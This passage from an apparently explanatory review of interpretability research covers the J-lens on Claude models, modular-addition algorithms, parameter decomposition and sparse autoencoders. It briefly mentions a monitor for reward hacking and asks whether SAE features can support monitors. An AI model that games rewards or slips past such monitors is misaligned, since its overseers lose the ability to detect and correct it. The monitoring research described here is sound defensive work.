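A Jacobian from the first prompt alone would link the direction to "8", because the model uses "spider" to produce "8" in that context. Such uses vary across prompts, but the tendency to output "spider" recurs. Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts therefore picks out words that the model is generally ready to output when the direction is active.

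On the prompt about legs, the J-lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The steps of a longer calculation also appear in order. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. The lens's top word is 21 about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers.

### The J-space

The J-lens gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, which is a row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. There are more words than dimensions, so combinations of these directions could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that combine only a few J-lens directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. In the middle layers, about 25 directions are typically active at once. They account for no more than 10% of the variance of the activations,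 so the lens doesn't describe most of the model's internal state.

To find out whether the model uses this small part, the researchers exchanged one concept for another. Let $V$ have the directions for "spider" and "ant" as its columns. The swap is

$$c = V^{+}h \qquad h' = h + V\bigl(\sigma(c) - c\bigr)$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The vector $c$ contains the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. Everything perpendicular to the two directions stays the same. After this swap, Claude's top answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

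Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer itself. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction already contains some of "8", so that the swap inserts the answer directly. If it did, swapping "spider" for "ant" should work at the same layers as swapping 8 for 6.

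Other directions for the same concept might work equally well in the swaps, so their success doesn't show that the J-space is special. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues found directions for the intermediate concepts from average activations on related prompts, without using the lens. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space, typically 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder.

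| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Part inside the J-space | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder worked mainly by changing the J-space at later layers. This is the strongest evidence that the J-space has a causal role in multi-step questions, because the directions did not come from the lens.

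Other tasks bypass the J-space. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The word "Spanish" was visible in the lens in both cases, so a word's appearance there does not show that the model is using it for the task.

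Ablation gave similar results. At each position, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given text. On school mathematics problems, performance fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

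The results for single-step facts like the Space Needle's location are mixed. Gurnee and colleagues list one-step recall among the tasks that don't require the J-space. But ablating the J-space lowered Sonnet 4.5's score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, to well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

### Replications and refinements

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers have tried the J-lens on other models. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda describes a replication on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. Tests with misspelled words and with prompts in other languages worked, and swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported thinking about. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

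A more important difference is that, on the two-step questions, swapping the answer in Qwen always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda thinks the questions were too easy and used pairs, such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. If so, changing "France" may partly change "Paris" directly. The timing results on Claude were meant to rule out this objection. Nanda still finds the overall evidence for a shared working memory convincing. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses but to produce many false positives.

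*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) found that the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at revealing the model's next token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small, and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Recovering the next token is a poor test of a method for finding intermediate concepts, and even on Claude the J-lens rarely shows the next token before the last few layers. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting the five tokens after the next one, a test that should have suited it better. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so these results may not extend to larger models.

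Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the J-lens. The basic version can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it has no direction for most phrases. Its output is also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, either because those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or because the lens fails to detect such content.

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) gives evidence that the J-lens is at least partly at fault. The R-lens computes the matrix using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse heatmaps, to stop errors from building up on the way back through the network. On the word "sushi" in "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens does not show it until layer 14. The layer 2 result could be a simple association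 between the two words. But on most of the models tested, removing the R-lens's directions for intermediate concepts reduced accuracy on two-step questions much more than removing the J-lens's did.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026) described a further refinement, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The original lens gives every position equal weight, so positions with very noisy gradients distort the average. The J++ lens groups similar activations at each layer, computes a Jacobian for each group and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard groups that give poor results. It also uses the R-lens's rules and filters out spurious words.

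Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens reveals intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, though they present the work as preliminary. Filtering out odd words is bound to make the lists more plausible, so swaps and ablations are a better test of whether the lists are also more faithful. The lens still uses a single linear map per layer for all prompts.

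## Reading an algorithm from the weights of a network that does modular addition

An explanation of a network's weights could cover every possible input, unlike the results of patching or lenses. The best-known attempt concerns a tiny transformer that adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out most of its algorithm.

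Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because 15 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. For this network, the divisor is 113 instead of 12. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Its input is $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and its output is a logit for each possible answer $c$ from 0 to 112. Its training data was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

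### Addition as rotation

The network's embedding matrix places each number on a circle, at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$. Here $w = 2\pi k/113$, and the whole number $k$ is the frequency, or how many times the numbers go round the circle. The attention heads and MLP then add the two angles using standard trigonometric identities:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

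The output matrices compare the result with every possible answer:

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens only when $c$ is the right answer.

The calculation is easy to do by hand with 12 numbers and a frequency of 1, so that each number is 30° further round. For 10 + 5, the angles are 300° and 150°. The first identity gives $0.5 \times (-0.87) - (-0.87) \times 0.5 = 0$, and the second gives $(-0.87) \times (-0.87) + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1$. The point $(0, 1)$ is at 90°, which is where 3 lies. The scores for some of the possible answers are:

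| Answer $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.13 higher than its neighbours. Adding a second frequency increases the gap between the right answer and the best wrong answer to 1. With 113 numbers, a single frequency would separate them even less, giving the right answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The trained network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

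### Four lines of evidence

The first clue was that the researchers found periodic patterns throughout the network. They applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the embedding matrix. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a significant size, and later parts of the network used five of them. Attention weights and neuron activations also rose and fell regularly as $a$ and $b$ changed.

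The second line of evidence came from the matrix that connects the neurons to the logits. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduced this matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size. When the researchers measured the neuron activations along these directions, $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$ explained 93% to 98% of the variance.

Third, Nanda and colleagues looked at individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Each of these neurons also contributed to the logits only at its own frequency.

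The last test was ablation. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits substantially increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neuron activations raised the loss to 5.27, above the 4.73 that results from assigning equal probability to every answer.

The ablations are the strongest evidence, because the other three results show only that the formulas fit. But the ablations lowered the loss, and an exact description of the network would have left it unchanged. The network therefore also contains something that slightly interferes with the task and that the algorithm leaves out.

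### Gradual learning before a sudden jump

Knowing the algorithm let the researchers look for it earlier in training. They wrote the logits as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$ and defined two measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the constant term and the waves for $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$ at the five key frequencies remain. It measures how well the network would do with the algorithm alone.
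- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are missing and everything else remains. A network that has memorised its answers should still do well, because memorisation does not depend on a few particular frequencies.

| Passes through the data | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls | Memorisation |
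| 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises | Circuit formation |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | Cleanup |

During the second phase, the network gradually replaced memorised answers with the algorithm, though test loss barely changed. Test loss fell only when training removed the rest of the memorised solution. Nanda and colleagues attribute both changes to weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, because the algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their networks did not grok.

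Both measures depend on the key frequencies of the finished network, so they explain the jump in hindsight. The researchers had no way to predict when it would happen.

### The clock and the pizza

Another network can behave the same way and use the same circles but combine the numbers differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add numbers modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and another had its attention weights fixed so that it always weighted $a$ and $b$ equally. Both learned the task perfectly and placed the numbers on circles.

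The paper calls the algorithm that adds the angles the clock. Adding angles requires multiplying values from the two inputs, which attention can do because its weights depend on the input. The network with fixed attention instead averages the two points:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint lies at half the total angle, or directly opposite, so the network still has to double the angle. Absolute values are enough for this, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. The answers therefore divide the disc into slices, and the researchers call this algorithm the pizza. The two algorithms produce different logits:

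$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c) \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

On the 12-number circle, the midpoint of 10 and 5 is at 225°, which doubles to 450°, or 90°. The midpoint of 1 and 2 is at 45°, which also doubles to 90°, so both sums give 3. However, the first midpoint is only 0.26 from the centre, while the second is 0.97 from it. These distances are the pizza algorithm's logits for the right answer, whereas the clock algorithm's logit is 1 in both cases. The pizza algorithm fails completely for opposite numbers because their midpoint is always at the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies.

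The measurement that best identified the pizza was distance irrelevance. It tests whether the logit for the right answer, $L$, depends on the difference between the inputs:

$$q = \frac{\text{average standard deviation of } L \text{ among pairs with the same } a-b}{\text{standard deviation of } L \text{ among all pairs}}$$

A low value means that the difference between the inputs accounts for most of the variation, as the pizza formula predicts. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17, and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. A second measure is the cosine similarity between the gradients of a logit with respect to the two input embeddings. It averaged 99% with fixed attention and 33% with ordinary attention. The clock multiplies the inputs, which makes the gradients differ, so high similarity rules it out.

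The researchers also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention and found a clear switch from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as attention increased. But neither algorithm explains every network. Only about a third of the one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and the researchers left the others mostly unexplained.

### Attempts to unify them

Later work made the distinction between the clock and pizza algorithms less clear. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network with fixed attention, which should use the pizza algorithm. But the clock formula fitted its logits better, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 compared with 0.86 for the pizza formula. They attributed this to a weaker wave that most neurons also carry at twice their main frequency. This wave supports the right answer where the pizza algorithm is weakest, so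 the combined logits look like those of the clock algorithm.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single description of clock and pizza networks, which differ in detail. The Chinese Remainder Theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders when divided by several different numbers. The groups of neurons in these networks do something similar but approximate. For example, in a network that works modulo 59, a group with frequency 15 favours answers about 3.9 apart. Each group narrows down the candidates, and the right answer is the one they all favour. The paper finds this pattern in both kinds of network.

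Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim, that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They start from the observation that a neuron's input, before ReLU, is approximately a sum of one wave in $a$ and one in $b$:

$$\cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R)$$

If the shifts $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are equal for each neuron, the neurons at one frequency represent only the sum of the two points on the circle, which gives the pizza's disc. If the shifts are independent, the neurons keep the two positions separate, which gives a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two shifts were nearly always equal, whether attention was fixed or ordinary. Even in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance within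 a group of neurons.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of network have similar representations at the MLP's input, but their gradients and logits still differ. Whether the networks use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is.

### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed the strictest criterion for an explanation of this kind, which is that it should lead to a short proof that the network is accurate. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but this takes a lot of computation. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation, because this is true of every network. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high accuracy with little computation.

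The researchers tested this on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has a single attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller number and copies what it attends to. The researchers wrote proofs that relied on this explanation to different degrees:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
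|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the paths through the network separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention matrices | 2 million | 31.6% |

Unlike an ordinary ablation, a proof must assume the worst possible value for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 5, and two unexplained parts can each reduce that lead by up to 3, but never on the same input. The lead is then always at least 2. Someone who doesn't know that the two reductions never happen together must allow for a lead of −1, and so cannot prove that the answer is right.

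Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified several matrices separately. The possible errors multiplied until the guarantee was useless, although the actual errors were small. They suspect there may often be no short explanation for why such errors stay small. Still, guarantees were tighter for networks that matched the simplified explanation more closely, even when the proofs were the same length. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers can use compact proofs to judge mechanistic explanations from any other method.

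Yip and colleagues applied the idea to modular addition. Earlier researchers had checked what the MLP produces by running it on all the inputs, but they had not explained how it doubles the angle. In the networks with fixed attention, a neuron whose input wave has a shift of $\phi$ writes to the logits with a shift of about $2\phi$. The shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

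$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b) + \phi\right)\right]\cos(wc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve. The estimate's actual error was 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. A proof that doesn't require running every input gave a much higher limit on the error, 48% to 70%. This limit applies to the MLP's main calculation, not to the accuracy of the whole network.

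An explanation can be right even when its guarantee is weak, as the gap between 5% and 70% shows. The integral describes the MLP well, but the researchers did not know how to prove efficiently that errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel. The strength of a compact proof's guarantee therefore depends on the available mathematics as well as the explanation.

### Splitting weights into parts automatically

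The researchers who studied modular addition knew what task the network performed, and the periodic patterns suggested which waves to look for. Nobody has comparable clues for most of the weights in a language model. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the hope of reading a network like a computer program and explains that superposition makes the weights hard to read directly.

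Parameter decomposition uses training to try to split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with most of them unnecessary on any particular input. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, estimated how much each component contributed to an output and kept only the highest-scoring ones (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025). In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) judged this version impractical because it needed too much computation and was sensitive to its settings.

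The stochastic version splits each weight matrix into simple pieces that each read from one direction and write to another. A second network predicts how important each piece is on a given input, and training removes random amounts of the unimportant pieces to check that the output stays the same. Goodfire reports that, in a toy model with five known directions, the method started with 20 pieces, found the five correct ones and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing.

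Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a language model with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. For each weight matrix $W$, it uses

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top + m_\Delta\Delta \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

Each $u_c v_c^\top$ is one piece, and $\Delta$ is the part of $W$ that the pieces don't reproduce. The importance $g_c$ is between 0 and 1, and $m_c$ is the fraction of the piece that remains. The method must keep a piece with an importance of 1, but it can remove any amount of $\Delta$ or of a piece with an importance of 0. Training keeps the outputs of $W'$ close to those of $W$ while making $\Delta$ small and the important pieces few and rarely needed. Some of the removals are random, and an optimiser chooses others to change the outputs as much as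 possible.

The output has to stay the same under every combination of removals. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would look unimportant under a weaker test, but removing either one alone changes the logit. Testing every combination also rules out a decomposition with a separate piece for every training example, because leftover pieces from other examples would disrupt the output.

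### How far the decomposition holds up

The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters, roughly half as many as GPT-2 small. VPD found about 10,000 active pieces in its 24 main weight matrices, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. The original model's loss was 2.71.

| What remains of the model | Loss | Share of original training needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| All the pieces, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82% |
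| Pieces after random removals | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The first row shows that the pieces add up to nearly the same network. The last row is a harder test of whether the method has found the parts that matter, and on that test the result performs like a model that has completed only an eighth of its training. Removals chosen to cause damage do much more harm. The researchers measured the change in output probabilities using KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical to the original ones. The divergence was 0.8 when the optimiser had 20 steps to find harmful removals, and 40 when it had 320.

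Perfect robustness may be the wrong goal, because an optimiser can exploit tiny random effects that would never matter in normal use. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is enough, but they expect that a better decomposition could be substantially more robust.

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. An ordinary circuit search for the fewest pieces that preserve this prediction found six. Some carry information that "princess" is female to the next position, and the others respond to the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. With only these six, the probability rose to 0.895. But under the stricter test, in which an optimiser could partly restore the pieces left out, it fell below 0.0005. A search that required robustness kept 150 pieces, and the same kind of test reduced the probability only to 0.443.

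The six pieces were almost exactly the strongest ones in the larger set, so the small explanation did capture part of the mechanism. But it wrongly left out the rest as irrelevant, when many of those pieces prevent the model from predicting other words. The faithfulness test for the indirect object identification circuit has a similar weakness, because it sets everything outside the circuit to fixed averages.

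VPD also does not require the assumption that an attention head is the natural unit of explanation. One pair of pieces makes several heads in the second layer attend to recent tokens. Removing the pair's query piece greatly reduced that attention, while removing any other query piece had little effect. Analyzing one head at a time would have split this mechanism into several parts.

The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but the largest model in the published results is far smaller than those in everyday use. The results also explain less than the work on modular addition, where researchers could write down the functions needed to calculate the output. The diagrams for "her" show which pieces influence one another on a particular prompt, but they do not contain those functions.

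## Sparse features, neurons and curves in a model that counts characters

Emails, source code and court rulings often have line breaks that keep each line within a fixed width. To predict such text, a language model has to work out whether the next word will fit on the line, but its input doesn't include the length of each token. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. It describes the same activations in two ways, as a set of separate features and as a single curve.

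The main example is a passage with lines of up to 50 characters. The last line has reached 42 characters with the word "called". The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters, counting its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit and the model should predict a newline.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits activations into features that nobody has to specify in advance. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activation has dimensions, and rebuilds each activation $x$ from a few of them:

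$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i) \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, $e_i$ is the direction the SAE uses to detect it, and $b_i$ and $c$ are constants. If every $d_i$ has length 1, a standard training objective is

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, discourages using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

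Suppose an activation is exactly $s$ times one dictionary direction and $c$ is zero. The loss is then $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = s - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that number is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature with a true strength of 5 gets a value of 4.5, and one with a true strength of 0.4 gets zero. The penalty therefore removes weak features and understates strong ones. TopK SAEs avoid the penalty by keeping only the $k$ features with the highest scores on each input.

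Training produces numbered directions without names. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model briefly describes what the passages have in common. Another model can then test the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a variant that shares one dictionary across several layers. Theirs had 10 million features.

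### Ten features, one curve

Two of the features active on the word "called" seemed to track the position in the line. One was active when the line so far had between 35 and 55 characters, and the other when it had between 45 and 65. To find similar features, the researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged every feature's activation at each character count. The activations of ten features rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. Their ranges overlapped, so two or three were active at a time, and features for higher counts covered wider ranges.

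This pattern suggested that the ten features might be approximating something continuous. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after the second layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance among these averages. In that six-dimensional space, the averages formed one twisting curve, with the count increasing from one end to the other. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, they got almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

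A curve is a compromise between two simpler ways to store a number. With a separate direction for every count, the model would need 150 dimensions. With a single direction, it would have to make the vectors for high counts very long or put neighbouring counts so close together that noise would make them hard to tell apart. The curve keeps all the vectors at similar lengths and still separates neighbours. But 150 vectors in six dimensions cannot all be orthogonal, so some distant counts end up more similar than closer ones. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this effect in a simple simulation, where points on a sphere attract their neighbours and repel all the others.

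A linear probe would not have revealed the curve, because it finds the direction along which the count increases most steadily and ignores how the activations bend in other directions. A probe that predicted the count from the residual stream after the first layer had an $R^2$ of 0.985, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that the model stores the count along a single line.

### Comparing the count with the line width

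The model also represents the width of earlier lines at the newline tokens, on a similar curve. Certain attention heads compare this width with the current line's character count. The query at the current word contains the count, and the key at the last newline contains the width. Each head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full, whatever the width is.

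A simple example with counts and widths on a circle shows why the curve matters. Each character adds 2°, and the head rotates the count forward by 16°, or eight characters. Its score is the cosine of the angle between the rotated count and the width. For a count of 42 and a width of 50, both angles are 100°, so the score is 1. For a count of 60 and a width of 100, the angles are 136° and 200°, so the score is 0.44. If the model stored each number along a single direction instead, the head could only multiply them. The scores would then be proportional to 2,100 and 6,000, and the head would respond more when 40 characters were left than when eight were left.

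The output of one of these heads was about the same with 5 characters left as with 17, so one head isn't enough to tell how many are left. Other heads in the same layer rotate the curve by different amounts, and their combined output distinguishes all the values in the relevant range. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others.

The model then has to compare the space left with the length of the next word. Near the end of the network, it represents these two quantities along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary gave a higher score 91% of the time to a position that needed a line break than to one that didn't. Some errors arise because the model sometimes predicts the wrong next word.

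Several attention heads in the first two layers compute the count. For the first few tokens after a newline, each head attends to the newline. Later it spreads its attention over recent tokens. This pattern gives a rough estimate of how many tokens the line contains. The head in effect multiplies that estimate by the average token length, about four characters, and then corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads across both layers raise this to 0.97. The output of each first-layer head lies along a nearly straight line, so the curve appears only when the outputs are added.

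### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues changed the count on the "aluminum" passage:

$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average activation at a count of $c$. They made this change in three early layers, at "called" and at the word before it, keeping the two counts consistent. Changing only the part inside the six-dimensional space was enough to alter whether the model predicted a newline. Separately, they removed that space from one early layer. The model's loss rose sharply where the next token was a newline but barely changed elsewhere. A similar pair of experiments confirmed that the model uses its representation of the characters left.

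The experiments show that this small part of the residual stream controls line breaking. They are not evidence for describing it as a curve rather than as ten features, because the features reconstruct nearly the same curve and both descriptions would predict the same results.

The researchers also used their account to disrupt the model's prediction by changing only the input text. In lists of code changes, the characters "@@" mark the start of a new section, and some of the counting heads attend to them. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" passage drew the heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction that another newline came next, which originally had a probability of 0.79. The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings. Most left a newline as the top prediction, and the few that badly disrupted it were mainly code symbols such as ">>" and "}}". The more a string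 distracted the counting heads, the more it tended to lower the probability of a newline.

### What the features and the curve leave out

The curve explains the comparison more simply than the features do, but the researchers would probably not have found it without them. They had first tried to use only probes and patching, and this went badly. A probe can test for a quantity only after someone has thought of it, and they did not know that the model represents the line width separately from the character count, or that it does so only at newlines. They were also looking for single directions.

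The features were also confusing at first, because dozens of them seemed to be vaguely about newlines and reading the passages that activated them did not show how they differed. The differences became clear only when the researchers used synthetic text with controlled line widths. For example, the same short label would fit three features that were all active between about 20 and 45 characters into a line. But one responded at every line width, another responded more strongly on long lines, and the third responded more strongly near the end of the line. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compared position features in publicly available models with their automatic labels and also found cases where the labels failed.

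The dictionary also makes a simple operation look complicated, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". If ten count features interact with ten width features, fully describing one head takes 100 numbers, although a single rotation produces all of them.

The geometric description covers less of the computation. Researchers can plot a curve for the character count because they know the count at every token and can average the model's activations at each count. They have no such scale for the model's expectation that the next word is "aluminum", so they relied entirely on features there. Neither description explains how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words of several tokens.

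### How researchers judge a dictionary

The simplest measure of an SAE is its reconstruction error. To find out whether the error matters to the model, researchers replace the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. They often report the result as loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

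$L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when the activations are all zero. Suppose the original loss is 3, zeroing raises it to 12, and the SAE raises it to 3.5. The SAE has then recovered 94% of the loss. But zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that almost any replacement scores well by comparison. An increase of 0.5 is also large. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues split into weight components, an increase of 0.23 was equivalent to undoing seven-eighths of the training.

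Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs available at the time into a language model usually made it perform like a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Following a computation through several layers would require several SAEs, which could make the damage worse. Leo Gao replied that he agreed the "loss recovered" metric gives misleadingly big numbers, but argued that researchers should also judge SAEs by how well they can explain when each feature is active. Neel Nanda replied that converting a loss into computing power is difficult in practice, and that nobody really knew how to evaluate an SAE.

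Better reconstruction can even make individual features less reliable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether features that were active on a sentence stayed active when the sentence was paraphrased with the same meaning. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and varied how many features could be active at once:

| Features allowed at once | Rare features that survive a paraphrase |
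|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% |
| 64 | 59.1% |
| 128 | 49.7% |

Over the same range, the largest dictionary's reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89. Dictionary size made little difference to reliability. When more features are allowed, the scores just above and below the cutoff are closer together, so a small change in wording can push a rare feature out. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Some rare features may represent the wording itself and should then change with a paraphrase. But an SAE with excellent reconstruction could still be a poor basis for a monitor that must recognise the same idea in different words.

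SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tests SAEs on eight measures, which cover label quality, whether features separate different concepts, and practical uses such as removing knowledge from a model. Across more than 200 SAEs, better reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Researchers often use SAE features as detectors or for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports that Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge after the researchers strengthened a feature for the bridge. This showed that the feature had a causal effect, but not that an SAE was the best way to get that effect.

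Several comparisons in 2025 found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually don't outperform simpler methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested detectors on 113 datasets, including conditions that should favour SAEs, such as scarce or mislabelled training data. Adding SAE-based detectors to standard methods brought no consistent improvement. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues compared methods for detecting concepts and steering behaviour in two Gemma models. Simple approaches such as difference-in-means, the method behind Goodfire's monitor for reward hacking, were best at detection, and writing the instruction in the prompt was best for steering. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

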